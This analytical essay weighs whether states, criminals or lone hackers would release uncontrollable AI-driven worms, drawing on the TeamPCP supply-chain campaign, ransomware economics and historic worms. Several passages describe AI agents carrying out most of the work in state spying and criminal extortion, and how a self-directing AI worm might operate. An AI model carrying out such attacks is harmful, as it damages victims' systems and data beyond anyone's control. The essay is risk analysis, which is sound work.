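Any state, even one with a great deal to lose, could release such a weapon because its leaders wrongly believe they can control it. Secrecy makes this mistake more likely, because few people outside the unit that built the weapon can examine it, and the unit has an interest in reporting success. In a crisis, leaders may have only hours to decide and no time for an independent test. They may also accept a weapon they know is unpredictable if they expect it to have an effect they can't get any other way.

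### Competition over autonomous agents

A state might also lose control of a weapon it built for a narrower purpose. Governments have ordinary military reasons to want autonomous hacking agents, which plan and carry out attacks with little or no human direction. Destructive cyberattacks now take months of skilled preparation, and a software update can ruin the work. An agent could study a network, adapt when the network changed, and stay hidden for long periods without contacting its operators. Many copies could do the work of hundreds of people. This would have helped Russia in 2022, when it had too few hackers to keep up a fast pace of attacks.

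Governments appear to have begun delegating hacking to AI agents. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign, probably run by a Chinese state-sponsored group, in which AI agents did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work against about 30 targets.

Fear of attribution could push states toward more autonomous cyberweapons. Human operators may leave traces when they set up a server, send a command or repair a broken operation. Investigators of the December 2025 attack in Poland relied heavily on such traces. An agent that does these jobs itself leaves fewer links to its government. So the threat of punishment, which usually encourages restraint, also gives a state a reason to give up the control channel that would let it steer or stop the weapon.

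Dubber and Lazar argue that military competition makes this more dangerous. States already see cyberattacks as a cheap way to threaten stronger rivals, they say, and power, water and fuel supplies are the most useful things to threaten. Each state therefore wants agents that can attack such infrastructure, and wants them as soon as possible, even if they are not fully tested. Dubber and Lazar doubt that a treaty could stop this, because a state that disclosed its exploits to prove its honesty would make them worthless.

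The argument is plausible, but it rests on how states might behave rather than on any known case of a state deploying such an agent without testing it. It may also overstate how useful these threats are. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen found that cyber operations between rival states won political concessions only about 4 percent of the time from 2000 to 2014, usually alongside sanctions or military threats. The United States and China might also decide that early agents are too unreliable, or that their lead would be too brief to be worthwhile. They could instead automate separate tasks, such as scouting a network, and leave a person in charge of the whole operation.

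Competition also gives states a stronger reason to own such agents than to let them spread without limits. Fear of escalation should still restrain governments that have them. Those governments would probably damage each other's systems more often, but try to keep the damage below what might start a war.

### An accident involving nuclear command

That restraint works only if governments can predict what their agents will hit. The most dangerous mistake would be to hit the systems that warn of nuclear attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. Some of the satellites and networks in these systems also serve conventional forces, so an agent sent to disrupt an ordinary military network could accidentally disable part of an enemy's nuclear warning system.

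The victim might take this for the start of a nuclear first strike, particularly during a crisis. A Russian missile would take about 25 minutes to reach the United States, so American leaders would have little time to find out whether a failure was an accident. The two countries expanded a direct communications link in 2013 to deal with serious cyber incidents, but the Kremlin said in November 2024 that the crisis hotline was not in use.

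The danger seems modest today, at least for the United States. Much of its nuclear command equipment is old and has few connections to other networks, and senior commanders have called the cyber threat to it fairly minimal. But modernization will add connections and commercial software. The states with the best intelligence, such as the United States and China, are the most likely to know which systems to avoid. A less capable state could hit one of these systems without knowing its connection to nuclear weapons, and a worm that spread everywhere could hit one without anyone targeting it.

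### A weapon of last resort

A state might build an uncontrollable worm hoping never to use it. Dubber and Lazar describe a "cyber dead hand", an automated system that would retaliate if an attack killed a country's leaders or cut it off from the internet. The name comes from Cold War plans for nuclear retaliation that would go ahead even if nobody was left to order it. Dubber and Lazar think a cyber dead hand would appeal most to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons.

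A state's threat to release a worm that would also hurt its own country is hard to believe in normal times, but easier to believe if that country has already been destroyed. The worm would harm neutral countries too, so they would have a reason to discourage attacks on its owner. Revealing most cyberweapons also helps the enemy patch the flaw they use, but a self-directing worm doesn't depend on one flaw.

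But such a worm would make a poor deterrent in other ways. Enemies might doubt that it worked, because a convincing test of a worldwide worm would be an attack, whereas a nuclear power can test a bomb where everyone can detect it and no one gets hurt. An attack that cut the country's connections might trap a worm stored at home, and copies placed abroad in advance could be found or could escape. A system that treated lost contact with the capital as proof of an attack could also react to a damaged cable or a shutdown ordered by the government itself. Neutral countries that learned of the weapon might decide to disarm its owner rather than protect it.

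### The comparison with biological weapons

Biological weapons show that governments will keep weapons that could hurt their own people. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them, and then it secretly expanded its program. It prepared smallpox as a weapon, though the disease spreads from person to person and could have come back across the Soviet border. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and the program continued.

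Iraq treated its biological weapons as a last resort. It filled 25 missile warheads with biological agents before the 1991 Gulf War, and later told United Nations inspectors that commanders had advance permission to fire them if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad. This arrangement was secret at the time, so it could hardly have deterred anyone.

Other governments decided the risk was too great. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program in 1969, saying that such weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences." The United States could do without them because it had nuclear weapons, which a small, isolated state usually lacks.

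A state may also keep a weapon without ever using it. Neither the Soviet Union nor Iraq is known to have used its biological weapons in war. Japan did use them in China during the Second World War, and the results support Nixon's judgment. According to a captured Japanese soldier, more than 10,000 Japanese troops fell ill in 1942 after entering an area their own side had contaminated.

The comparison with biological weapons fails in several ways, most of which make a worm more tempting. A worm mainly destroys data and disrupts services, so leaders may feel less horror at releasing one than at spreading a disease, even though people can die when hospitals are disrupted. A worm is also much cheaper to keep. The Soviet biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of people at large sites, while a small team could store a worm on a few computers, where inspectors would be unlikely to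 find it.

A government can vaccinate its own people against smallpox before releasing it, but it has no equivalent protection against a worm that devises new attacks as it spreads. This gives it a reason to be more cautious about releasing the worm.

Stored worms are also easier to steal than stored germs, because a thief can copy a worm and leave the original in place. After outsiders copied and published the National Security Agency's exploits, North Korea took only four weeks to turn one into the WannaCry worm.

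## Why do criminals prefer malware they can control?

Most cybercriminals want money, and an uncontrollable worm is a bad way to make it. A ransomware gang has to find victims who can pay, bargain with them, restore their data, and avoid drawing enough police attention to get caught. A worm that spreads indiscriminately makes all of this harder. Halstead and Righetti know of no criminal group outside government that has released a worm designed to infect and damage as many systems as possible.

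Criminals do use self-spreading code when it helps them earn money. TeamPCP, a group that released several worms in 2025 and 2026, is the hardest case to explain. It added code to destroy data in Iran, boasted about its attacks, and apparently gave its worm away for anyone to use.

### How ransomware makes money

In a typical ransomware attack, one group writes the malware and runs the payment system, while partners called affiliates break into companies and keep most of the ransom. An affiliate looks for an organization that has money and can't tolerate downtime. Before locking the victim's files, the affiliate often copies them so the gang can also threaten to publish them. It may read the victim's accounts or insurance policy before setting the ransom.

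Then the two sides bargain, sometimes for weeks. Halstead and Righetti point out that negotiating with many small victims costs more than negotiating with a few rich ones. The gang also has to restore the files of victims who pay, because later victims will want to know whether earlier ones got their data back. That requires a separate key for each victim and a way to tell who has paid, which WannaCry lacked.

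Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted roughly $820 million in ransomware payments in 2025, down from a record of about $1.25 billion in 2023. Coveware, which negotiates on behalf of victims, reported that only 23 percent of the victims it dealt with in the third quarter of 2025 paid. The median payment was $140,000, so two payments of that size would exceed what WannaCry earned from 230,000 infected computers.

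### The cost of too much attention

Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, infected about 10 million Windows computers and joined them into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines controlled by one operator. The botnet could have been used to send spam, steal bank details or knock websites offline, but Halstead and Righetti report that the Ukrainian crime group behind Conficker never used it for a significant attack. It had become "too hot to use" because it had spread further than the group intended and security researchers all over the world were watching it.

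Fear of arrest may not have been the only reason. A coalition of companies and researchers blocked many of the web addresses that Conficker's copies checked for orders, and Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to an arrest. The botnet's size prompted both responses, which left its owners with less control over it and more to fear from using it.

The ransomware group DarkSide attracted too much attention even though it didn't use a worm. In May 2021 an attack with its ransomware led Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast, to shut its pipeline for several days. Filling stations ran out of fuel as drivers rushed to buy it, and the company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million in bitcoin. DarkSide said it wanted to make money, not cause problems for society, and announced within a week that it was closing. US authorities later recovered most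 of the bitcoin.

Russia rarely prosecutes hackers who attack foreigners, but Halstead and Righetti consider this case an exception because the attack had caused a diplomatic incident with the United States. Russia made the arrests in January 2022, during an operation against another gang, REvil. A US official said one of the men arrested was responsible for the pipeline attack. A newer ransomware group, BlackMatter, had already said it would not attack certain sectors, to avoid similar trouble.

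These arrests are weaker evidence about the risks gangs face in 2026. Russia made them while negotiating with the United States, and invaded Ukraine about six weeks later. A Russian gang that annoys the US government now probably has less to fear from its own police.

### Sparing the country that shelters them

A gang in Russia has a strong reason to avoid Russian victims. The authorities tolerate it on the understanding that it attacks only foreigners, and a worm that shut down a Russian bank, even by accident, would break that understanding. Halstead and Righetti list this as a separate risk from foreign pressure, because the government sheltering a criminal is also best placed to punish them.

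Much criminal malware checks a computer's language or keyboard settings and stops if they match a country the attackers want to avoid. An early version of Conficker spared machines with a Ukrainian keyboard. In a targeted attack, this check is only a backup, since the attackers usually know which company they have broken into. A worm's author doesn't know who each victim is and must rely on the check, even though it is imperfect.

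### Self-spreading code that earns money

Self-spreading ransomware can make sense inside one victim's network. The attackers want to lock as many machines as possible before administrators react, and they can demand a single ransom because one organization owns all the machines. In early 2021, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI found a version of the Ryuk ransomware that copied itself from machine to machine within a Windows network. The attackers had already chosen the victim, so automatic spreading saved them time without adding thousands of other victims to negotiate with.

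Worms that cross from one organization to another usually earn money in other ways. Halstead and Righetti examined 17 major worms from 1999 to 2017, of which four were clearly meant to make money and two more may have been.

| Worm | Year | Machines infected | What it did | Data-damaging? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig (possibly for money) | 2003 | More than 1 million | Sent spam | No |
| Mimail | 2003 | About 21,000 | Stole card details, in some versions | No |
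| MyDoom (possibly for money) | 2004 | About 500,000 | Built a botnet | No |
| Storm Worm | 2007 | 1 million to 50 million | Built a botnet | No |
| Conficker | 2008 | About 10 million | Built a botnet | No |
| WannaCry | 2017 | About 230,000 | Locked files for ransom | Yes |

WannaCry is the only one of the six that damaged data, and people working for a government wrote it. The other five could earn money only if the infected machines kept working, preferably without their owners noticing the infection.

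Malware that mines cryptocurrency, using a victim's processing power to earn digital coins, also depends on staying unnoticed. In 2020 a group called TeamTNT spread a worm through badly secured cloud servers (computers that companies rent over the internet) to mine cryptocurrency and collect login credentials. In the weeks before WannaCry, other criminals used the same leaked exploit to install a mining program called Adylkuzz. It did not copy itself, and it closed the opening it had used so that rival malware couldn't follow. The security company Proofpoint thought this might have slowed WannaCry down.

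### TeamPCP's first worms

TeamPCP emerged in late 2025. Pluto Security's *The cast* (2026) describes a group of at least 17 people with one public spokesperson and a naming style that pays tribute to TeamTNT. Mascellino's *TeamPCP Traced Back to 2020 Cryptojacking Operation* (2026) reports that the security company Oligo linked the group to cryptocurrency mining going back to 2020. But that link depends on shared servers and tools. ramimac.me's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026), a tracker kept by the security researcher Rami McCarthy, describes this overlap as weak evidence in a scene where several groups work together.

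In December 2025, TeamPCP began spreading a worm through poorly secured cloud services, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the website of the journalist Brian Krebs. The group then stole login credentials from the networks it had entered and demanded money from the victims. Researchers at the security company Flare found little new in its methods. The group's strength was automating well-known techniques, so its conspicuous attacks exposed few scarce exploits.

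Its later worms spread through software packages, which are free components that programmers download from public collections such as npm and use to build much of their software. An attacker who steals one programmer's credentials can publish a poisoned version of that person's package. Other programmers who install it lose their own credentials, which the attacker uses to poison more packages.

TeamPCP's biggest early success came from poisoning Trivy, a security tool that checks software for weaknesses. In late February 2026 an attacker stole a credential from Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) explains that Aqua replaced its credentials but missed some. On March 19 TeamPCP released a poisoned version of Trivy through every official channel at once. The victims included the European Commission and GitHub, the Microsoft-owned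 site where millions of programmers store their code. Later that month the group poisoned LiteLLM, which connects software to more than 100 AI models. One analysis found that this attack collected secrets from more than 2,500 organizations.

Pluto Security reports that TeamPCP had a stated rule against attacking hospitals, small businesses, non-profits, governments and small developers. Yet the European Commission was among the victims, which shows that such a rule offers little protection when malware spreads through software that anyone might install.

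### A wiper for Iran

TeamPCP added a wiper to its malware the weekend after the Trivy attack, three weeks into the war between the United States, Israel and Iran. The malware, which the security company Aikido named CanisterWorm, checked whether a machine used Iran's time zone or had Farsi as its default language. If so, it was supposed to wipe the machine or, if it controlled a cluster of cloud servers, every server in the cluster.

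Charlie Eriksen, the Aikido researcher who analyzed the wiper, told KrebsOnSecurity that there was no reliable way to tell whether it had destroyed anything. It was active only briefly, and Iran was largely cut off from the internet at the time. Members of the group were bragging on Telegram about stealing data from large companies, and Eriksen thought the attack on Iran might just be a way to get attention.

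CanisterWorm was reckless, but TeamPCP kept some control over it. The group hosted the malicious code on a blockchain-based service that outsiders could not easily shut down. Over the weekend, the group changed the code repeatedly and switched it on and off, which let it steer the attack and stop further downloads. It had the least control over who was hit, because it relied on time zones to choose targets, and a time zone is a poor guide to who owns a computer.

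### Mini Shai-Hulud and the public release

On May 11, 2026, TeamPCP released another package worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, named after a worm that appeared in September 2025. Many reports credit TeamPCP with both worms, but according to McCarthy's tracker, the group only borrowed the name. The new worm spread through popular packages, including some linked to the French AI company Mistral. Dataminr estimates that the May attacks affected more than 170 packages with a combined 518 million downloads, but the download count probably reflects how popular the packages were rather than how many machines the worm infected.

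Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes a worm with two features relevant to control. The worm quit if a computer's language was set to Russian. McCarthy notes that this check is common in malware and is weak evidence of where its developers live. The two people whom police later arrested lived in Australia. The worm also monitored the credential it had stolen on each machine and tried to delete the user's files if anyone revoked that credential.

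Cancelling stolen credentials is normally one of the first things a victim does, so the second feature punished victims for defending themselves. The group may have wanted to make them hesitate and so protect its access. But the threat works only on victims who know about it, and most would learn of it too late. The feature also let software on each machine destroy data automatically, without anyone in the group judging whether that victim was worth harming.

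The next day, what appeared to be the worm's complete source code turned up on GitHub. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) reports that it was signed "Love - TeamPCP" and included instructions for users to insert their own encryption keys and control servers. Akamai could not confirm that it was identical to the code used the day before. TeamPCP and the criminal forum BreachForums then offered $1,000 to whoever used the worm to compromise the most popular packages, according to Gooding's *TeamPCP and BreachForums Launch $1,000 Contest for Supply Chain Attacks* (2026).

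TeamPCP had a business reason for giving away a working tool. Dataminr found that the group planned to buy whatever access the contestants gained, and used the contest to find recruits. The group would sell the results while other people took the risk of breaking in. By June the release had led to copycat attacks, according to Flare's *Supply Chain Ransomware* (2026).

The release also ended any control TeamPCP had over how people used the worm, since the group could not recall the code once others had downloaded it. Anyone with a copy could remove the Russian-language check, make the destructive part easier to trigger, or add an AI model to choose the next target.

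### Money, ideology or attention?

Google's threat analysts class TeamPCP as financially motivated, and *The Spice Must Not Flow* (Larsen, 2026) describes a scene of "fragile egos", betrayals and mistakes behind its attacks. The group tried to make money by extorting victims, selling data, and announcing a partnership with a ransomware group called Vect, though that relationship later cooled. After copying about 3,800 of GitHub's internal code repositories, it put them up for sale at $50,000.

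In *TeamPCP Interview Transcript*, a member called "T" told the interviewer, Yalon, that the group wanted money as quickly as possible and had stopped encrypting victims' files because selling stolen data earned just as much. This is evidence that criminals prefer malware they can control, since a thief who sells data has no files to restore and less reason to disrupt the victim's business. But T also said that the Iranian wiper was mostly for fun. He condemned the governments of both Iran and Israel, and said that any collateral damage would help the group sleep better.

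The alleged leader gave a similar account in July, according to an August article by KrebsOnSecurity (2026). He said he had earned about $20,000 in total, had never cared much about money or fame, and found criminal hacking fun. He also mentioned friendship and needing a distraction after treatment for drug addiction. In Risky Business' *Brian Krebs on TeamPCP Arrests* (2026), Krebs says the man mainly wanted to see how far he could push things and didn't seem to appreciate how much damage the group was causing.

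These two accounts may come from the same person, because the alleged leader used the name "T" in the group's chat room. People facing arrest also have reasons to sound less greedy. The charges against him include handling criminal proceeds of at least $100,000, which is hard to reconcile with his figure of $20,000 unless most of the money went to others. He also said he had stopped working for the group in March, so his motives might not explain what it did in May.

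Ideology is the weakest explanation. TeamPCP's members shared no obvious political aim. KrebsOnSecurity links one of them to an Australian neo-Nazi organization, but the group attacked companies and governments of all kinds. The wiper was the only part of the campaign with a clear political target, and it was short-lived.

TeamPCP probably did most of its work for money and the rest for fun and attention. It stole credentials, sold data and bought access from contestants for commercial gain. The Iranian wiper earned nothing and brought the group publicity in the middle of a war, which a careful criminal would have avoided. Eriksen says that TeamPCP is not a state group, "not quite organized cybercrime, and not purely ideological".

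### The arrests and their cost

Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, in Perth on August 26, 2026, after investigating with the FBI since April. Police charged the men with 14 offenses in total. According to SecurityWeek's *Australia Arrests 2 Alleged TeamPCP Hackers*, the alleged leader could face 3 to 20 years in prison. Accounts published so far don't report a trial in either case. The FBI was investigating other suspects in several countries, but McCarthy's tracker lists only these two arrests.

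AFP (2026), a transcript of the Australian Federal Police's press conference with the FBI, gives the fullest official estimate of the harm. The malicious code may have compromised more than 1,000 organizations and exposed over half a million credentials, with clean-up costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Even if the whole group earned $2 million, a hundred times what its alleged leader claims, that would be at most 1 percent of a clean-up costing $200 million or more.

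TeamPCP's visibility hurt it in several ways. Security companies followed it for months and passed information to the police. Krebs traced the alleged leader partly through old forum accounts and a company whose name was one of his hacker nicknames. The criminal group ShinyHunters hacked TeamPCP and shared its internal conversations with police and researchers. In July GitHub made one of its tools wait three days before automatically installing new versions of packages, which gives defenders time to find poisoned ones. TeamPCP's attacks had made its own method less effective, much as a conspicuous worm leads defenders to patch the flaw it exploits.

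A gang based in a less cooperative country might not have been arrested. The Australian police said criminals of this importance are rarely within reach, because most are in countries where arrest isn't possible. TeamPCP's suspects lived in a country that cooperates closely with the FBI, so they had unusually good reason to be careful, but they weren't. Krebs thinks the alleged leader stopped caring about the consequences almost from the start. The threat of prison had little effect on him, but the arrests may still deter criminals who weigh their risks more carefully.

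### What criminals do with AI now

AI could change the economics of crime without making uncontrollable weapons more attractive. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how criminals used the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. The company chose the most notable cases it had found. It can see only what people do with its own models, so its records would not include a gang that runs an open-weight model on its own or stolen hardware.

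Several cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, which steals data and demands money to keep it private. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. Another broke into a company that supplies online software and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. It also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work.

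These attacks reached many victims at once, as a worm would, but people made the important decisions. Anthropic says that humans set the targets and reviewed the stolen data, while AI agents did most of the rest. The operators often didn't understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the AI, but they could still decide which company to extort.

Criminals also steal API keys, the secret codes companies use to access the AI models they pay for. Anthropic found that a thief can sell a stolen key, use it for free computing power, and hide behind it, because the activity appears under the real owner's name. One attacker spent about three weeks using a victim's stolen key to attack other organizations. Stolen keys make attacks cheaper, but they also give thieves a reason to stay unnoticed, because a key stops working once its owner cancels it.

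### Would AI weaken the preference for control?

A self-directing AI worm could run on its victims' computers, so Guan and colleagues argue that each new infection would cost the attacker nothing. That saving has limited value to criminals, because copying malware is already cheap, while bargaining, restoring files, laundering money and avoiding the police are not. Conficker's owners paid almost nothing for each of their 10 million infections and still couldn't make good use of them.

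AI could make bargaining much cheaper. An AI agent could answer thousands of victims at once in their own languages, judge from their files how much each could pay, and send a working key to everyone who paid. More than a week after WannaCry appeared, victims had made about one payment for every 760 infected computers, averaging roughly $380. If better service raised that rate tenfold, a worm of the same size would earn about $1.2 million.

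Criminals who choose their victims already ask for more than that from a single victim. One Russian-speaking group in Anthropic's report stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one organization and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, though the report does not record any payment. A worm with ten times WannaCry's reach might earn $12 million on the same assumptions, which would tempt many gangs. But it would have more than two million victims, many of whom have never bought cryptocurrency, and draw far more police attention than any of TeamPCP's attacks.

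AI negotiation weakens one of the reasons for control, but AI also makes targeted extortion more effective. The same agent that can bargain with a dentist's office can search a large company's files for the most embarrassing documents. If AI doubles what a gang earns from targeted extortion, a worm would also have to earn more before the gang chose it. A gang that wants to reach thousands of organizations can steal their data without damaging it, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did.

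In the undated article *AI worms*, Max Heinemeyer of the security company Darktrace doubts that criminals would release an AI worm, for three reasons: they lack the technical skill, the damage would bring intense police pressure, and their existing methods already make plenty of money. The first reason is less convincing now, because the Toronto researchers built their prototype around a free model and common weaknesses. The other two still apply to established gangs.

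These reasons apply less well to groups like TeamPCP. Eriksen argues that language models have made it easier to carry out an attack after reading about it, so people can now operate on a large scale without having learned the caution that used to come with experience. "T" disagrees, and told Yalon that a child with an AI model still couldn't reproduce the group's attacks, even with the source code. The copycats that followed the code's release suggest that at least some people could reuse it, though it is unclear how much AI helped them.

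A criminal group could release an uncontrollable worm while still trying to make money. It might build a worm that steals credentials, spreads to new networks on its own, and destroys files if a victim tries to remove it, so that victims leave it in place. The group could not limit the damage simply by leaving the worm unused, as Conficker's owners could when their botnet grew too large, because the worm would still destroy files whenever a victim tried to remove it.

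## Would terrorists, nihilists or lone hackers release one?

Lone hackers have released many worms, usually when they were young and often without expecting much damage. Nobody has publicly traced a major worm to a terrorist group. Some people want destruction for its own sake, but most who have tried to cause it on a large scale have lacked the skill. A self-directing AI worm would require less skill from all of these attackers.

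### The record of past worms

The 17 major worms that Halstead and Righetti studied come from Johansmeyer's dataset of costly cyber events. Thirteen of the worms appeared before 2005. Individuals wrote three of these and probably wrote another five, a group of Indian hackers wrote one, and it is unknown who wrote the other four.

The table counts the worms by apparent aim. Some had more than one possible aim, and the table omits five worms (about 30 percent) whose motives are unknown.

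| Aim | Clear cases | Possible cases |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 4 | 2 |
| Damage to chosen targets | 2 | 2 |
| Widespread destruction | 0 | 4 |
| Proving the author's skill | 0 | 2 |

Therefore, 12 percent of the worms may have been meant to prove their authors' skill, and about a quarter to cause widespread destruction. The four in the second group are Melissa, Code Red, ILOVEYOU and Sasser, but none is a clear case. Melissa's author said the damage was accidental. Nobody has identified who wrote Code Red, which also attacked specific websites. The people who wrote ILOVEYOU and Sasser confessed, and their motives seem to have been more ordinary.

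Halstead and Righetti reason that the people who wrote the five unexplained worms probably wanted to cause destruction or prove their skill, since none of the worms had an obvious way to make money. Some of the worms may also have been experiments that went wrong.

Most of the early worms did harm by flooding networks with traffic, and only two of the 13 were built to damage data. These cases are good evidence that some individuals will release a disruptive worm, but weaker evidence that they would release one designed to destroy files everywhere.

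### Morris, ILOVEYOU and Sasser

The first famous internet worm was an experiment that went wrong. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released it in November 1988. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. He designed the worm to spread widely without interfering with normal work.

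Before copying itself onto a computer, the worm checked whether a copy was already there. Morris worried that defenders would program their computers to falsely report a copy, so he made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one. He underestimated how often copies would check the same computer. If they checked one 70 times in a day, for instance, it would end the day with about ten extra copies competing for its processing power. Shutting down a computer stopped the copies on it, but people typically did that only every week or two.

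Within 24 hours, the worm had hit an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, according to the FBI's account, *The Morris Worm*. Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. A court sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. He later became a professor at MIT, according to PC Gamer's *Remembering the Morris Worm, the first internet felony*.

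Morris did not intend harm and had built in limits, but he misjudged how they would work. A student or security researcher experimenting with an AI worm could make a similar mistake with a far more capable program.

The ILOVEYOU worm did much more damage. On May 4, 2000, people around the world began receiving an email with an attachment that looked like a love letter. Opening it overwrote files, stole passwords and sent the same email to everyone in the victim's address book. The worm reportedly infected 45 million machines within a day. Much of the cost came from organizations that disconnected their own networks to keep the worm out.

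Its author was Onel de Guzman, a computer science student in Manila. Twenty years later, he told Computer Weekly's *Revealed* that he had wanted other people's passwords because he couldn't afford internet access. He said he had sent an earlier version only to people in the Philippines, then made it able to spread and gave it a title that would tempt anyone to open it. He sent the new version to someone in Singapore and went out drinking. He learned what had happened when his mother told him police were hunting a hacker in Manila.

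Halstead and Righetti, citing press coverage from 2000, say de Guzman apparently wanted to prove his skill. His own account may be self-serving, but in both versions he let the worm spread worldwide without much thought for the consequences.

Philippine authorities charged him in June 2000, and investigators said he could face 20 years in prison (Ryu, 2000, *Philippines / Love Bug Indictment*). But the country had no law against hacking when he released the worm, so prosecutors dropped the case, and he now runs a phone repair booth.

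Sven Jaschan was a German 17-year-old when he created the Sasser worm, which spread among Windows computers in May 2004 without anyone having to open an attachment. Police arrested him a week after its release. *Sasser Worm Creator Sentenced* (Sayer, 2005) reports that the court noted the energy he had put into making the worm faster and his "mischievous glee" when he succeeded. Prosecutors also considered whether he wanted to bring in customers for his mother's computer repair shop, according to DW's *Sasser Worm Author May Have Tried to Help Mom's PC Shop* (2004).

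Jaschan received a 21-month suspended sentence and 30 hours of community service. An adult could have faced up to five years in prison. By the time he was sentenced, he was working for an antivirus company, according to Pinsent Masons' *Sasser worm author avoids prison*.

None of these three authors went to prison, but Melissa's author received a 20-month sentence. All three had careers and reputations to lose, so the threat of punishment might have stopped them if they had expected so much damage or thought they would be caught. Showing off still seems to motivate some hackers, including members of TeamPCP.

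### How reliable is the record?

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) expands the dataset to 24 events, from 21 in an earlier version that Johansmeyer described in War on the Rocks. He is open about the data's weaknesses. He found 93 damage estimates in 20 sources, many of which are popular lists of the worst viruses with no explanation of method. Ten events have only one estimate or several identical ones. Where estimates conflicted, he relied heavily on his own judgment, and he calls his figure for one 1998 virus "loosely ring-fenced guesswork."

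An event makes the list only if its estimated loss reaches $800 million in 2025 dollars, so an inflated estimate can add a minor worm. The FBI put Melissa's damage at $80 million, which would have excluded it, but Johansmeyer treated that figure as an outlier and used $1.3 billion. Infection counts are no more reliable. Halstead and Righetti give 500,000 to 1 million for Sasser, while DW's *Sasser Worm Maker Gets Light Sentence* (2005) reported as many as 18 million.

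The downward trend is more believable than the dollar amounts. None of the four post-2017 events Johansmeyer lists is a worm. Halstead and Righetti attribute the decline to better defenses, including email filters and regular patches. A change to Windows in 2004 raised the share of users with up-to-date software from 5 to 90 percent.

Worms also became harder to write. A 2018 study cited by Halstead and Righetti estimates that ILOVEYOU took one person two weeks and Sasser took two months. Halstead and Righetti think WannaCry and NotPetya each needed at least a year of work by someone with state-level skill. If so, individuals stopped releasing major worms mainly because they could no longer write them.

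The dataset's high threshold also excludes smaller attacks by individuals. In 2016 three young Americans built Mirai, self-spreading malware that hijacked hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers to knock websites offline. In 2017 an anonymous vigilante claimed to have disabled more than 10 million insecure devices with malware called BrickerBot, supposedly so that nobody else could hijack them. In 2019 someone who said he was 14 used malware called Silex to wipe about 2,000 devices.

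The people who wrote BrickerBot and Silex destroyed strangers' devices without choosing the victims individually, though neither program was a true worm. These cases suggest that a few people were still willing to cause indiscriminate damage after 2005, even if they could reach only the most poorly protected machines.

### Why has no terrorist group released a major worm?

The standard definition of cyberterrorism, from Denning's *Testimony before the Special Oversight Panel on Terrorism* (2000), is an unlawful attack or threat of attack on computers or data that aims to intimidate or coerce a government or its people for political or social ends. The attack must also cause violence or enough harm to generate fear. Severe economic loss would count, so a worm could qualify even if nobody died.

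Halstead and Righetti know of no terrorist group that has launched a significant data-damaging worm. They think a terrorist group behind one of the unexplained worms would probably have claimed credit. The closest case on their list is Yaha, which Indian hackers released in retaliation against Pakistani hackers. The hackers had a political motive, but their target was narrow: the worm tried to knock Pakistani websites offline.

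Maura Conway, who studies terrorists' use of the internet, set out the main arguments that cyberterrorism is unlikely in *Against Cyberterrorism* (Communications of the ACM, 2011). The most familiar is that terrorists lack the skills. Researchers could identify only eight people with training in computing in a sample of 404 members of violent Islamist groups. A group could hire outside hackers, but it would risk infiltration and could not easily judge their competence.

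Conway also argues that cyberattacks give terrorists less publicity than bombings. Terrorists want dramatic images, and a failed power grid provides few compared with an explosion. They also want everyone to know that the event was an attack. If terrorists had caused the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, she writes, it would have been a "spectacular failure," because people took it for an accident. She adds that a group that wants to destroy infrastructure can usually do so more easily with explosives than with a cyberattack.

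In a 2004 report for the United States Institute of Peace, the communication scholar Gabriel Weimann also found that fears of cyberterrorism were exaggerated. He still thought it should appeal to terrorists because it offers anonymity, media attention and a way to do massive damage. Anonymity helps individual attackers avoid arrest, but their organization usually wants public credit for the attack.

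Many groups also need the internet. At its peak in 2015, Islamic State produced more than 1,100 items of online propaganda a month, and its supporters had tens of thousands of Twitter accounts. A worm that disrupted phones and payment systems worldwide would cut such a group off from recruits and donors and harm the communities the group claims to defend.

In *Is Cyberterrorism a Real Threat?*, Conway later argued the other side. She still found no attack that met Denning's definition, but thought one was becoming more likely. Islamic State had recruited Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who had been jailed for earlier attacks. The group or its supporters broke into the Twitter accounts of US Central Command and Newsweek in 2015. Those attacks were unsophisticated, but US forces considered Hussain dangerous enough to kill in a drone strike that August.

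Conway also suggested that groups could find skilled sympathizers online without bringing them into the organization, much as Islamic State had inspired strangers to carry out vehicle attacks. SSRC's *Is Cyber Terror Next*, an essay written after the September 11 attacks, describes a crude precedent in which a London group directed its members to a web page where they could join an automated attack on Israeli websites with a single click.

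### Which of these obstacles could AI remove?

AI would most directly reduce the need for skill. A group with a capable open-weight model would also rely less on outside hackers, which would lower its risk of infiltration. It would still have to judge whether the weapon worked, and building the first self-directing worms may require expert help.

The most powerful worms still take great skill to build. Halstead and Righetti think the hardest part is developing what they call an elite exploit, which needs no action by the victim, gives deep access and works on widely used software. In a preliminary, AI-assisted search, they found nine plausible examples that attackers had used since 2020. Spyware companies and states had developed all nine. But a worm that relies on many common weaknesses, as the Toronto prototype did, might not need an elite exploit.

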